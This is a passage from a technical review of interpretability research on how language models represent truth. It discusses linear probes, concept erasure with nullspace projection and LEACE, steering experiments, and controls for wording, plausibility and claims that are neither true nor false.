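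Mahadik and Skapars cite this study for the finding that the geometry of probes predicts transfer, but that finding comes from Ying and colleagues. Natarajan and colleagues used the correlations to group probes. The only direct follow-up so far is therefore by Ying and colleagues.

Low values of the Mahalanobis cosine also need a baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar data-weighted measure to compare whole weight matrices. It first calculates the measure for random matrices, because unrelated matrices can look alike when the data vary along only a few directions. The same is true of probes. Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations have fewer than 100 effective dimensions. If the activations varied equally along exactly 100 directions, two random probes would typically have a Mahalanobis cosine of about ±0.1, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56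 or 0.44. The FLEED probes' AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic answers is no better than a random direction might achieve.

### One axis for each factual relation

World facts are usually a single category in these comparisons. Vicidomini split them into 33 relations from CounterFact, including a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer and the continent a place is on. The study covers 14 models, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

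Vicidomini takes pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differ in one content word, and subtracts the false sentence's activation from the true one's. The axis is the strongest direction in these differences, rather than a probe trained for each relation. Swapping the labels within a pair only changes the sign of the difference, which leaves the strongest direction unchanged, so the method needs labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true".

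To find out how much a single axis misses, Vicidomini compared it with a logistic-regression probe in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, at layer 16:

| Material | AUROC of the axis | AUROC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

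The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements correctly. Vicidomini concludes that models represent truth in roughly one dimension for facts they have learned, and in more dimensions when they haven't learned the facts or the material is mixed.

However, the gap only measures how far the strongest direction in the differences falls short of the best direction that training can find. It can't measure the number of dimensions, because a linear probe also scores statements along a single direction. On the mixed material, the best direction still had an AUROC of 0.841, almost as high as on CounterFact alone. This suggests that one direction can serve both datasets and that the untrained method misses it. The first two gaps are also too close together to show much about knowledge, given that the gap on the same CounterFact test ranged from 0.007 in an instruction-tuned Gemma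 2 model to 0.150 in a Granite model.

### How the axes are arranged

Vicidomini next fitted an axis for each relation, using 60 pairs and the layer where truth was easiest to read, and calculated the cosine between every two axes, giving 528 cosines per model. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so their axes can't be compared directly. Vicidomini instead correlated the tables of cosines for every pair of models, using only relations on which both models' own axes had an AUROC above 0.6.

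Sampling noise limits how high such a correlation can go, so Vicidomini rebuilt each table from four different samples to see how closely the versions matched. If one model's tables correlate with each other at 0.80 and another's at 0.90, the expected correlation between the two models is at most $\sqrt{0.80\times0.90}\approx0.85$. An observed correlation of 0.68 would then be corrected to $0.68/0.85=0.80$.

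Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models, with a corrected mean of 0.798 and a range from 0.488 to 0.983. It was somewhat higher within model families (0.861) than between them (0.786).

The figure of 0.798 measures agreement between models, not whether the relations share a truth direction. The 14 models could agree closely on an arrangement in which most of the axes were nearly perpendicular. Another of Vicidomini's measurements, the product of the three pairwise cosines among any three axes, addresses that question more directly. Reversing one axis changes the sign of two cosines, so the sign of the product doesn't depend on which end of each axis we call "true". Nearly every product would be positive if all the axes leaned towards one shared direction, and about half would be negative if the axes were unrelated.

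| Model | Triples with a negative product | Relations with AUROC above 0.6 (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, instruction-tuned | 1.7% | 29 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 27 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 14.3% | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 19.0% | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 26.7% | 24 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 30.5% | 13 |

In every model, fewer than 50% of the products are negative, which suggests that the factual relations share a component, though it is much weaker in some models than in others. Part of the difference between models is probably noise, because the percentages include relations that the model barely knows. OLMo has the most negative products and the fewest known relations.

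The arrangement may also reflect the words in the sentences rather than truth. Mother tongue, official language and languages spoken all have languages as answers, so their axes could resemble one another in every model because the sentences contain the same words. Vicidomini offers two controls. At an early layer, the tables of different models hardly agreed (0.027 on average), so the arrangement forms later. Before the first layer, all 528 cosines were exactly 1, which Vicidomini takes as proof that the word embeddings contain no such structure. These cosines carry no information, because they are measured at the full stop, which has the same activation in every sentence at that point, so the differences are all zero. Neither control rules out that later layers carry information about the answer words to the full stop.

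### The registered prediction for arithmetic

These 33 relations are all facts that a model either recalls or doesn't. Vicidomini ends the study with a prediction, recorded in advance, about truths that a model must compute. The proposed test uses pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", which differ only in the operator. If the result changed instead, the model could compare the sentence with a memorised string.

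The prediction is that the arithmetic direction will agree positively with the factual relations, but by less than 0.798. Vicidomini names two results that would refute it. An arithmetic direction perpendicular to the others would show that the shared geometry is limited to stored facts. An agreement of 0.798 or more would show that it makes no difference whether a model recalls a truth or computes it. The test would only be valid for sums the models can do, which at this size probably means single-digit arithmetic.

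Nobody appears to have published the test since Vicidomini announced it in July 2026. The nearest evidence is an earlier finding by Poulis and colleagues that arithmetic truth becomes readable in later layers than factual truth. An arithmetic axis fitted at the best layer for facts could therefore look perpendicular to the factual axis simply because the model hasn't computed the answer by that layer.

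The prediction also needs a more precise definition of agreement. The 0.798 benchmark compares tables of cosines between models, but whether two axes are perpendicular depends on the cosine between them within one model. An arithmetic axis could be nearly perpendicular to every factual axis in all 14 models, and the models' tables could still agree closely.

If the true sentence in each pair always contains a plus sign, the axis may only detect the plus sign. Adding pairs in which the subtraction is true, such as "5 − 2 = 3" and "5 + 2 = 3", fixes this for a difference of means, because the operator's effect cancels in the average. It doesn't cancel in Vicidomini's method, which doesn't take into account which sentence in a pair is true. If the operator changes the activation more than truth does, the strongest direction will separate plus from minus, much as the method found the polarity-sensitive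 direction when the pairs included negated sentences.

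## Removing or adding a truth direction

Transfer scores and angles describe what information a probe can read from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations. In concept erasure, they edit activations until no linear probe can recover a chosen property, then examine what is left. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether its answers change.

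### Removing directions one at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method called iterative nullspace projection to remove gender from word representations. To apply it to truth, train a linear classifier to tell true from false and scale its direction *w* to length 1. Then subtract from every activation its component along *w*:

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

The classifier now gives every activation the same score, so it can no longer separate true statements from false ones. The method then trains a new classifier on the edited activations, subtracts its direction too, and repeats this until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common label. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

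A linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated word vectors with 100% accuracy before removal and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85%, so the method hides a property only from linear classifiers.

### Erasing a property in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Making the average true and average false activations equal is therefore enough to keep linear classifiers from detecting truth. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest possible change to the data. It first "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and finds each one's component along the line between the two averages. It then undoes the rescaling on that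 component and subtracts the result from the original activation.

For a property with two values, the whole procedure reduces to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the true and false averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE reads how true a statement looks along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, but makes its edit along δ. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, it removes at most one direction in the whitened space when the property has two values.

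Nullspace projection, the older method, can remove far more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues used both to erase part-of-speech information, which had 18 categories, from a layer of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

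### What is left after removing the shared directions

Ying and colleagues adapted nullspace projection to look for truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B that differ in how widely they apply. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction, and repeated the process until they had five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the datasets, and the later ones also did well on all of them.

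They then removed directions common to only some kinds of truth: three for the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional claims, and six for the same group without logic. In the second stage, they went through the datasets one at a time and extracted four directions from whatever remained. These leftover directions still classified statements of their own kind accurately, and most fell to near chance on every other kind. (The count of shared directions removed beforehand is uncertain, because the paper's main text adds up to 14 and an appendix gives 21.)

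The hypothesis of shared and specific directions predicts this result, but a leftover direction may not represent truth. Each Gemini-written set has its own style of false claim, and a direction that detects that style would also work on that set and fail on the others.

### Whether many directions mean many representations

Several perpendicular directions that all separate true from false look like evidence for several representations of truth. A two-dimensional example shows that one representation is enough. Suppose the activation of a statement is

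$$h=(t+n,\;n)$$

where *t* is +1 for true and −1 for false, and *n* is some unrelated feature between −0.3 and 0.3. The model stores truth once, in the first number. A classifier can recover *t* exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so suppose it learns the direction (1, −1). After we remove that direction, a second classifier can use (1, 1), which gives $t+2n$. This lies between 0.4 and 1.6 for true statements and between −1.6 and −0.4 for false ones, so the second direction is also perfectly accurate. LEACE would subtract *t* from the first number and leave (*n*, *n*), with no truth signal at all.

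The second direction can look specific to one kind of truth. If *n* ranged evenly from −5 to 5 among logical claims, the direction (1, 1) would have an AUROC of about 0.6 on logic and 1 on facts, although the model stores truth in the same place for both. The direction (1, −1) would work on both. The two-stage procedure would then yield one shared direction and one that appears specific to facts.

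Experiments on gender suggest that this happens in real data. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used a single projection along the difference of means to hide gender from linear classifiers about as well as the earlier work had with 35 rounds. Ying and colleagues also found that applying LEACE, which removes a single direction, to one kind of truth reduced the AUROC of probes for that kind to about 0.5. The number of directions that nullspace projection finds is therefore a poor guide to how many truth signals a model has. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that nullspace projection is not ideal for erasure and use it because it yields several accurate directions.

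### Erasing one kind of truth

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one FLEED kind at a time, then retrained all the probes on the edited activations. No probe could then classify the erased kind. Probes trained on the other kinds still classified their own kind perfectly, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed completely on others, depending on which kind was erased and which kind the probe was trained on.

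The perfect scores on the remaining kinds show that these kinds don't depend on the erased direction alone. Ying and colleagues go further and conclude that the kinds of truth share overlapping sets of directions, some common to only a few kinds. As evidence, they fitted a model in which every group of kinds can have its own subspace. The fit gave the most weight to subspaces that three to six kinds share, and little to a fully general direction or to directions specific to one kind.

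Simpler arrangements can produce the same uneven transfer. Suppose that truth shifts the activations of empirical claims by (3, 0, 0), definitions by (3, 1, 0) and fictional claims by (3, 0, 1), with a little noise, equal in all directions. All three share the first axis, and definitions and fiction each have another of their own. A probe trained on any one kind works on the other two. If we erase empirical truth, the first axis disappears, leaving (0, 1, 0) for definitions and (0, 0, 1) for fiction. Separate probes can still classify definitions and fiction perfectly, but they no longer transfer between the two. If we erase fictional truth instead, empirical claims keep a shift of (0.3, 0, −0.9) and definitions one of (0.3, 1, −0.9), so probes still transfer between them.

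The fitted model assumes that erasing one kind of truth removes every subspace that kind uses. In the example, empirical claims and definitions still transfer to each other after fiction is erased, so the fit would include a subspace that those two share and fiction lacks. No axis in the example fits that description. The transfer survives because LEACE removes only one direction, which leaves part of the shared signal in a rotated form. The uneven transfer is good evidence that the kinds of truth are not all represented identically, but weaker evidence for directions that only a few kinds share.

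### Steering judgments about facts

These experiments measure what probes can recover after an edit, but a direction that probes can detect may have no influence on the model's output. In BERT, for example, Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, while probes detected it best at earlier layers.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth directions affect what a model says. They showed Llama 2 models two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third to label. While the model read the third statement, they changed its activations over the statement's last word and full stop, which they had identified as holding the truth value. They added a truth direction for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average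 true one, as measured by the probe.

They measured the result as a share of the natural gap between true and false statements. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over the statements. The effect on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

It is 0 if steering changes nothing, and 1 if the model now labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The effect on true statements is the mirror image. For difference-of-means directions, the effects were:

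| Direction trained on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The fourth row bears most directly on whether kinds of truth share a direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a direction learned only from comparisons of numbers changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary almost completely one way and by two-thirds the other way. Ying and colleagues would classify such comparisons as logic, so this is some evidence that the model uses one direction for both kinds of truth. The effect was much smaller in the 13-billion-parameter model.

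The last row is a demanding baseline, a direction derived from non-factual text that ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. It still made false translations look true about as well as most of the truth directions did, probably because true translations are also much more probable than false ones. The truth directions have a clear advantage only in making true statements look false, where the baseline scored only 0.27 in the larger model.

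The kind of probe mattered as much as the training data. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a logistic-regression direction trained on cities had effects of 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the difference-of-means direction, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering with difference-of-means directions switched the label in almost all cases for every model except Qwen.

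### Cones of truth directions

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked whether several perpendicular directions can each control a model's verdicts. They searched for a cone, which is a set of perpendicular directions and every mixture of them without negative weights. Every direction in the cone should have the same effect on the model.

They found the cones by gradient descent on a three-part loss. The first part rewards directions that, when added, make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and the second rewards directions that, when removed, make it answer "No" to true statements. The third penalises any change in how the model continues ordinary instructions. They then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone, removed each from the model's activations at every layer and token, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

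| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that truth occupies more than one dimension, at least in the larger models. But a model that uses only one direction would also have such cones. Suppose that the choice between "Yes" and "No" in later layers depends on the sum of two numbers in the activation. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet adding either one, or any positive mixture of them, raises the sum. With five numbers there would be five such directions, each with about 45% of the effect of an equally large step in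 the direction that raises the sum fastest. That may be enough to flip an easy answer in a large model but too little in a small one.

They also report that only the first axis of each cone had any similarity to the difference-of-means direction, and they interpret the other axes as additional structure. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the other axes' cosines with that direction were all around a billionth. Random directions in a space of that size typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the search procedure must have made these axes perpendicular to the difference of means, and their angle to it is not evidence about the model.

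The cones may also control the model's answer more than its judgment of whether a statement is true. All the training statements were simple facts about cities, chemical elements and animals, and "Yes" always meant true. When the models could answer freely, steering sometimes produced "Sí" or "Nein", which is as consistent with a direction for agreeing or disagreeing as with one for truth. Prompts in which "No" means true would distinguish these explanations.

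### The shared direction and factual questions

Ying and colleagues ran the only test that uses steering to compare shared and specific directions. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They then added each direction, multiplied by −2, at layer 15.

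The 14 specific directions raised this measure by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5% and lowering them by about 7%. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Where it favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the shared direction made both answers more likely, with a larger increase for the wrong answer.

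Ying and colleagues suggest that a shared direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's output. A probe could then detect every kind of truth using a direction that has no effect on the output. They also note that the shared direction mixes variation in factual truth and sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on SimpleQA than the shared one. A shared direction that includes it would push the model partly towards better factual answers and partly away from them.

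When effects are this small, it matters how much an arbitrary intervention would have changed the answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include such a check in their steering test by measuring how much more an intervention shifts the probability of correct tokens than the probability of random tokens.

### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

How Ying and colleagues found their directions may explain part of the result. Their shared direction is the weight vector of a trained probe, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for reading a concept is rarely the best for changing it. They tested a series of directions, from a covariance-corrected probe, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, to the plain difference of means, $\delta$, on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at strengths that equally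 disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text.

On TruthfulQA, the difference-of-means direction separated true from false answers less well than the best probe direction, but it shifted the models' preference for the true answer more. The best probe direction produced only 21–64% as large a shift.

The earlier example $h=(t+n,\,n)$ shows why. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. But truth changes only the first number, and adding (1, −1) raises the first number and also lowers the second. The resulting activation is unlike any that a true statement would produce, and part of the added vector is wasted on a change unrelated to truth.

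Using probe weights can't fully explain why the shared direction did harm, since the specific directions were also probe weights and mostly helped. But it may have caused the experiment to understate what a shared direction can do. A better candidate would be the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, computed over equal numbers of statements of each kind.

### Steering logical judgments

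SimpleQA contains only factual questions, so it can't show which directions a model uses to judge logic or common sense. A direction used only to judge arguments would look unused, because changing it wouldn't affect the answer to a question about a person's birthplace. Changing a shared direction might help with arguments but harm factual recall. Testing for these effects requires steering with directions from one kind of truth and measuring the effect on another.

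Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this for facts and logic. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines". Some valid arguments had false conclusions, and some invalid ones had true conclusions. The model judged whether each argument was valid in one task, and whether the conclusion, shown alone, was true in the other. For each task, the researchers took the difference between the model's mean activations before positive and negative verdicts as a direction. They then used each direction to steer the model toward the opposite verdict in the other task.

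In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the factual direction reversed a large share of the models' judgments about validity at some late layers, and the validity direction did the same to their judgments about facts. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. Two control directions, one for whether a request is harmful and one for which of two terms is more general, had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

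This is the best evidence that factual and logical judgments share a direction that a model uses. Both directions come from the last token before the verdict, however, so they may represent the approving answer the model is about to give. The controls make a general "yes" signal less likely, but "valid" and "true" are closer in meaning than either is to "harmless". The overlap also causes errors, because a model that confuses validity with truth tends to reject valid arguments with false conclusions.

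The representations of factual truth and logical validity overlap only partially. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the difference between the average activations of the two tasks to the activations of the 32-billion-parameter model. This reduced the influence of factual truth on the model's verdicts about validity from 0.348 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means that factual truth alone decides the verdict. Accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

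No comparable experiment among these covers everyday physical common sense. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary reasoning by using school science questions. A typical prompt stated that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, then gave an answer to a question about when its days are shortest. The researchers moved the premises towards "false" along a truth direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and used the same direction to measure how true the answer looked. Answers that followed from the premises lost up to about ten percentage points, while answers that contradicted them gained. If the model had only copied the altered signal forward, both would have fallen. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along the truth direction to work out what follows, though the small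 effect suggests that most of the inference doesn't depend on that direction.

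## Wording, plausibility and context as alternative explanations

A probe trained on facts may transfer to logic because it tracks some other feature that true claims of both kinds share, or fail to transfer only because the phrasing changes. Researchers have tested four such alternative explanations: the wording of the statements, their plausibility, whether they have a truth value at all, and the text that precedes them. Some of these make kinds of truth look more alike than they are, and others make them look less alike.

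### What the words alone give away

The wording-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* measure how much of a probe's score the bare text could explain. They see words, word pairs and short runs of letters. The best one for each dataset sets a floor, and only the part of a probe's score above the floor can count as evidence about the model. These are the floors for several of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, where guessing scores about 0.50:

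| Statements | Accuracy from the words alone |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 |
| Companies | 0.53 |
| Assorted common claims | 0.62 |
| Spanish translations | 0.65 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.99 |

Wording alone predicts almost perfectly whether a number comparison is true, though it predicts almost nothing about the truth of statements about cities. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, so a second number in the fifties is usually the smaller one. A classifier can therefore learn that "larger than fifty-..." sentences are usually true without representing quantity, and a probe's high score on new sentences of the same form shows little about the model.

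To measure transfer, the paper trains the text classifier on the same source statements as the probe and tests it on the same target. The probes use Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means method on Llama 2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Words alone | Probe, 13 billion | Probe, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
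| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows the words explain none of the transfer. The paper expresses this as the share of the available range that the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}=\frac{0.97-0.49}{1-0.49}\approx0.94$$

In the last row, by contrast, "than fifty" predicts a true "larger than" sentence and a false "smaller than" one, so the text classifier gets every test sentence wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model reverses in nearly the same way. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model no longer follows the wording, but it does not track truth well either, with a score of 0.55.

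The 0.35 in the third row is hard to interpret because the negated city sentences repeat the pairs in the plain ones, with "not" added and the label flipped. A classifier that has memorised the pairs therefore gets the negated sentences wrong. A simpler classifier that had memorised nothing scored 0.47.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text can undermine a published result. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama 2's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents these traits. The truth probes pass this check where they transfer to new subjects.

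The check is weaker than it looks for such transfers, though, because it rules out only cues in the words themselves. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have hardly any words in common, so a classifier that uses only words was bound to score near chance. A language model could represent something more abstract, such as whether a sentence reads oddly, and a probe trained on one dataset could use that on the other.

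Wording cues shared by several datasets, such as those Gemini's editing may have left in FLEED, make different kinds of truth look more alike than they are. A cue found in only one dataset makes them look less alike, because a probe that relies on it fails on the other datasets.

### The same claims in other forms

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether a model still separates true from false when the phrasing of a claim is unusual. They took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of exam-style questions, and altered them with typos, stray punctuation, inverted "Yoda" word order, negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity:

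$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the tokens of the statement and *P* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. Unexpected text has a high perplexity. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset and tested it on statements altered in the same way, so a low score can't be the result of an old probe failing to transfer.

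In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, probes on the original statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell in proportion when the changes were to typos, punctuation or word order. Translation lowered the AUROC more, though it hardly changed the perplexity. Negation affected neither, which agrees with the finding that a probe trained on negated sentences can classify them. Across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the score fell most steeply for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It fell about as fast on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form as on the rest.

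Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. But typos can also lower scores by destroying information. If noise turns "Palembang" into an unreadable string, no system could identify the city's country, and a lower score would not be due to the representation.

*How High Is 0.6?* shows how large this effect can be. Its author trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the best possible score can be calculated. When the test data changed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score obtainable from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about the same share of what was available, so its lower score was not evidence of a damaged representation.

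Haller and colleagues did not estimate such a ceiling for their altered statements, but one of their results suggests that it may have dropped. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's own verdicts, when they asked for them, deteriorated faster than the probes did. The model seems to have understood the altered sentences less well, which would have left less information about truth for a probe to find. A drop in accuracy on translated statements is harder to explain this way, because a good translation preserves the meaning. But machine translation makes mistakes, and accuracy on German fell by only a few points in the work of Bürger and colleagues.

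Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, made one change at a time, where most transfer tests make several at once. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

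| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam dataset: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Every claim here is a medical fact, so a change in the kind of truth can't explain the drop of 0.21. A loss of 0.2 between trivia and common sense is no bigger than this drop between two sets of medical exam questions, so it is not enough on its own to show that a model represents the two kinds of truth separately. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions and found that the difference in format did not account for the drop. They suspect that part of what a probe learns is tied to how a dataset was put together.

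Mishra and colleagues probably underestimated the drops, for two reasons. For each writing style, they reported results from the layer that did best on the test questions themselves, but for the exam datasets they fixed the layer in advance. They also asked the model in every prompt whether the answer was correct, and Poulis and colleagues found that such a question makes different directions more similar.

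Changes in phrasing and dataset make different kinds of truth look less alike. Logic comes as formulas, arithmetic as symbols and common sense as short stories, so comparing two kinds nearly always means comparing two styles as well.

### Probable text and plausible claims

True sentences are more probable than false ones in most collections of facts, so a truth probe may only detect how probable the text is. But Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability were negatively correlated for negated sentences in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

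We can work out how badly a pure probability detector would do on these sentences. The formulas that link the Mahalanobis cosine to AUROC also convert a correlation between scores and labels, under the same assumptions:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with probability | AUROC of a probability detector |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

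Marks and Tegmark's probe, which was right on 99% of the negated translations, can't have been reading probability.

The same calculation counts against probes trained only on affirmative sentences. Their predictions tend to reverse on negated sentences, as a probability detector's would. The polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues found has the same pattern, so it may partly encode how probable the text is.

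An improbable sentence can still be easy to believe, such as "The city of Paris is not in Italy." A feature that tracks how believable a whole claim sounds would handle "not" correctly and fail only on claims whose truth is surprising. Negated datasets can't be used to distinguish this feature from one that tracks truth, because they consist of negated obvious facts.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models label claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. They gave a model labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked it to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and common misconceptions. Both rules fit the examples, but they give opposite labels for the test claims.

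They ran this test on training snapshots of OLMo 3, in its 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and of Apertus, another model with public training data. The models switched abruptly back and forth between labelling what is true and labelling what sounds true, so performance did not rise steadily.

In a related test, the example answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and the model must do the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one the model uses.

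Wen and colleagues tested answers to prompts and did not train truth probes on the snapshots. But a probe trained on obvious claims has the same ambiguity as the model in the prompt, because its training labels fit both rules. If both features are available in the activations, the probe may learn either, and which one it learns could differ between two versions of one model.

The best evidence against the plausibility explanation in a fully trained model is Marks and Tegmark's steering control. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, their direction for likely text was much worse than the truth directions at making the model treat true statements about translations as false. However, the control uses probable text rather than believable claims, and no comparable experiment has used surprising truths.

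A feature that tracks whether a claim sounds true would make facts and common sense look more alike than they are, because everyday claims, such as those about falling glasses, are usually true when they sound true. Definitions and textbook logic would look similar too. Misconceptions would look separate because they sound true but are false, which may be part of why probes trained on TruthfulQA do so badly on other datasets. Sums would also look separate, since 37 + 15 = 48 sounds about as plausible as 37 + 15 = 52 to anyone who hasn't done the addition.

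### Claims that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to assign one of them to every claim, including claims about things that don't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes handle such claims in 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They collected true and false statements about city locations, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A calibration step on separate data let the two-way probes abstain by marking a statement "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels was credible for it.

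The probes seldom used it well, and often labelled invented claims true or false with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains three detectors, for true, false and neither, and reads every token of the statement. It was more accurate than the two-way probes and transferred better between the three subjects. The comparison somewhat favours this method because the score counts all three labels, so a two-way probe loses points on invented claims even if it separates true claims from false ones perfectly.

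They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Opposite directions would have a cosine similarity of −1, and these were clearly less opposed than that, especially with the method that transferred better. They infer that truth and falsehood are not two ends of a single axis.

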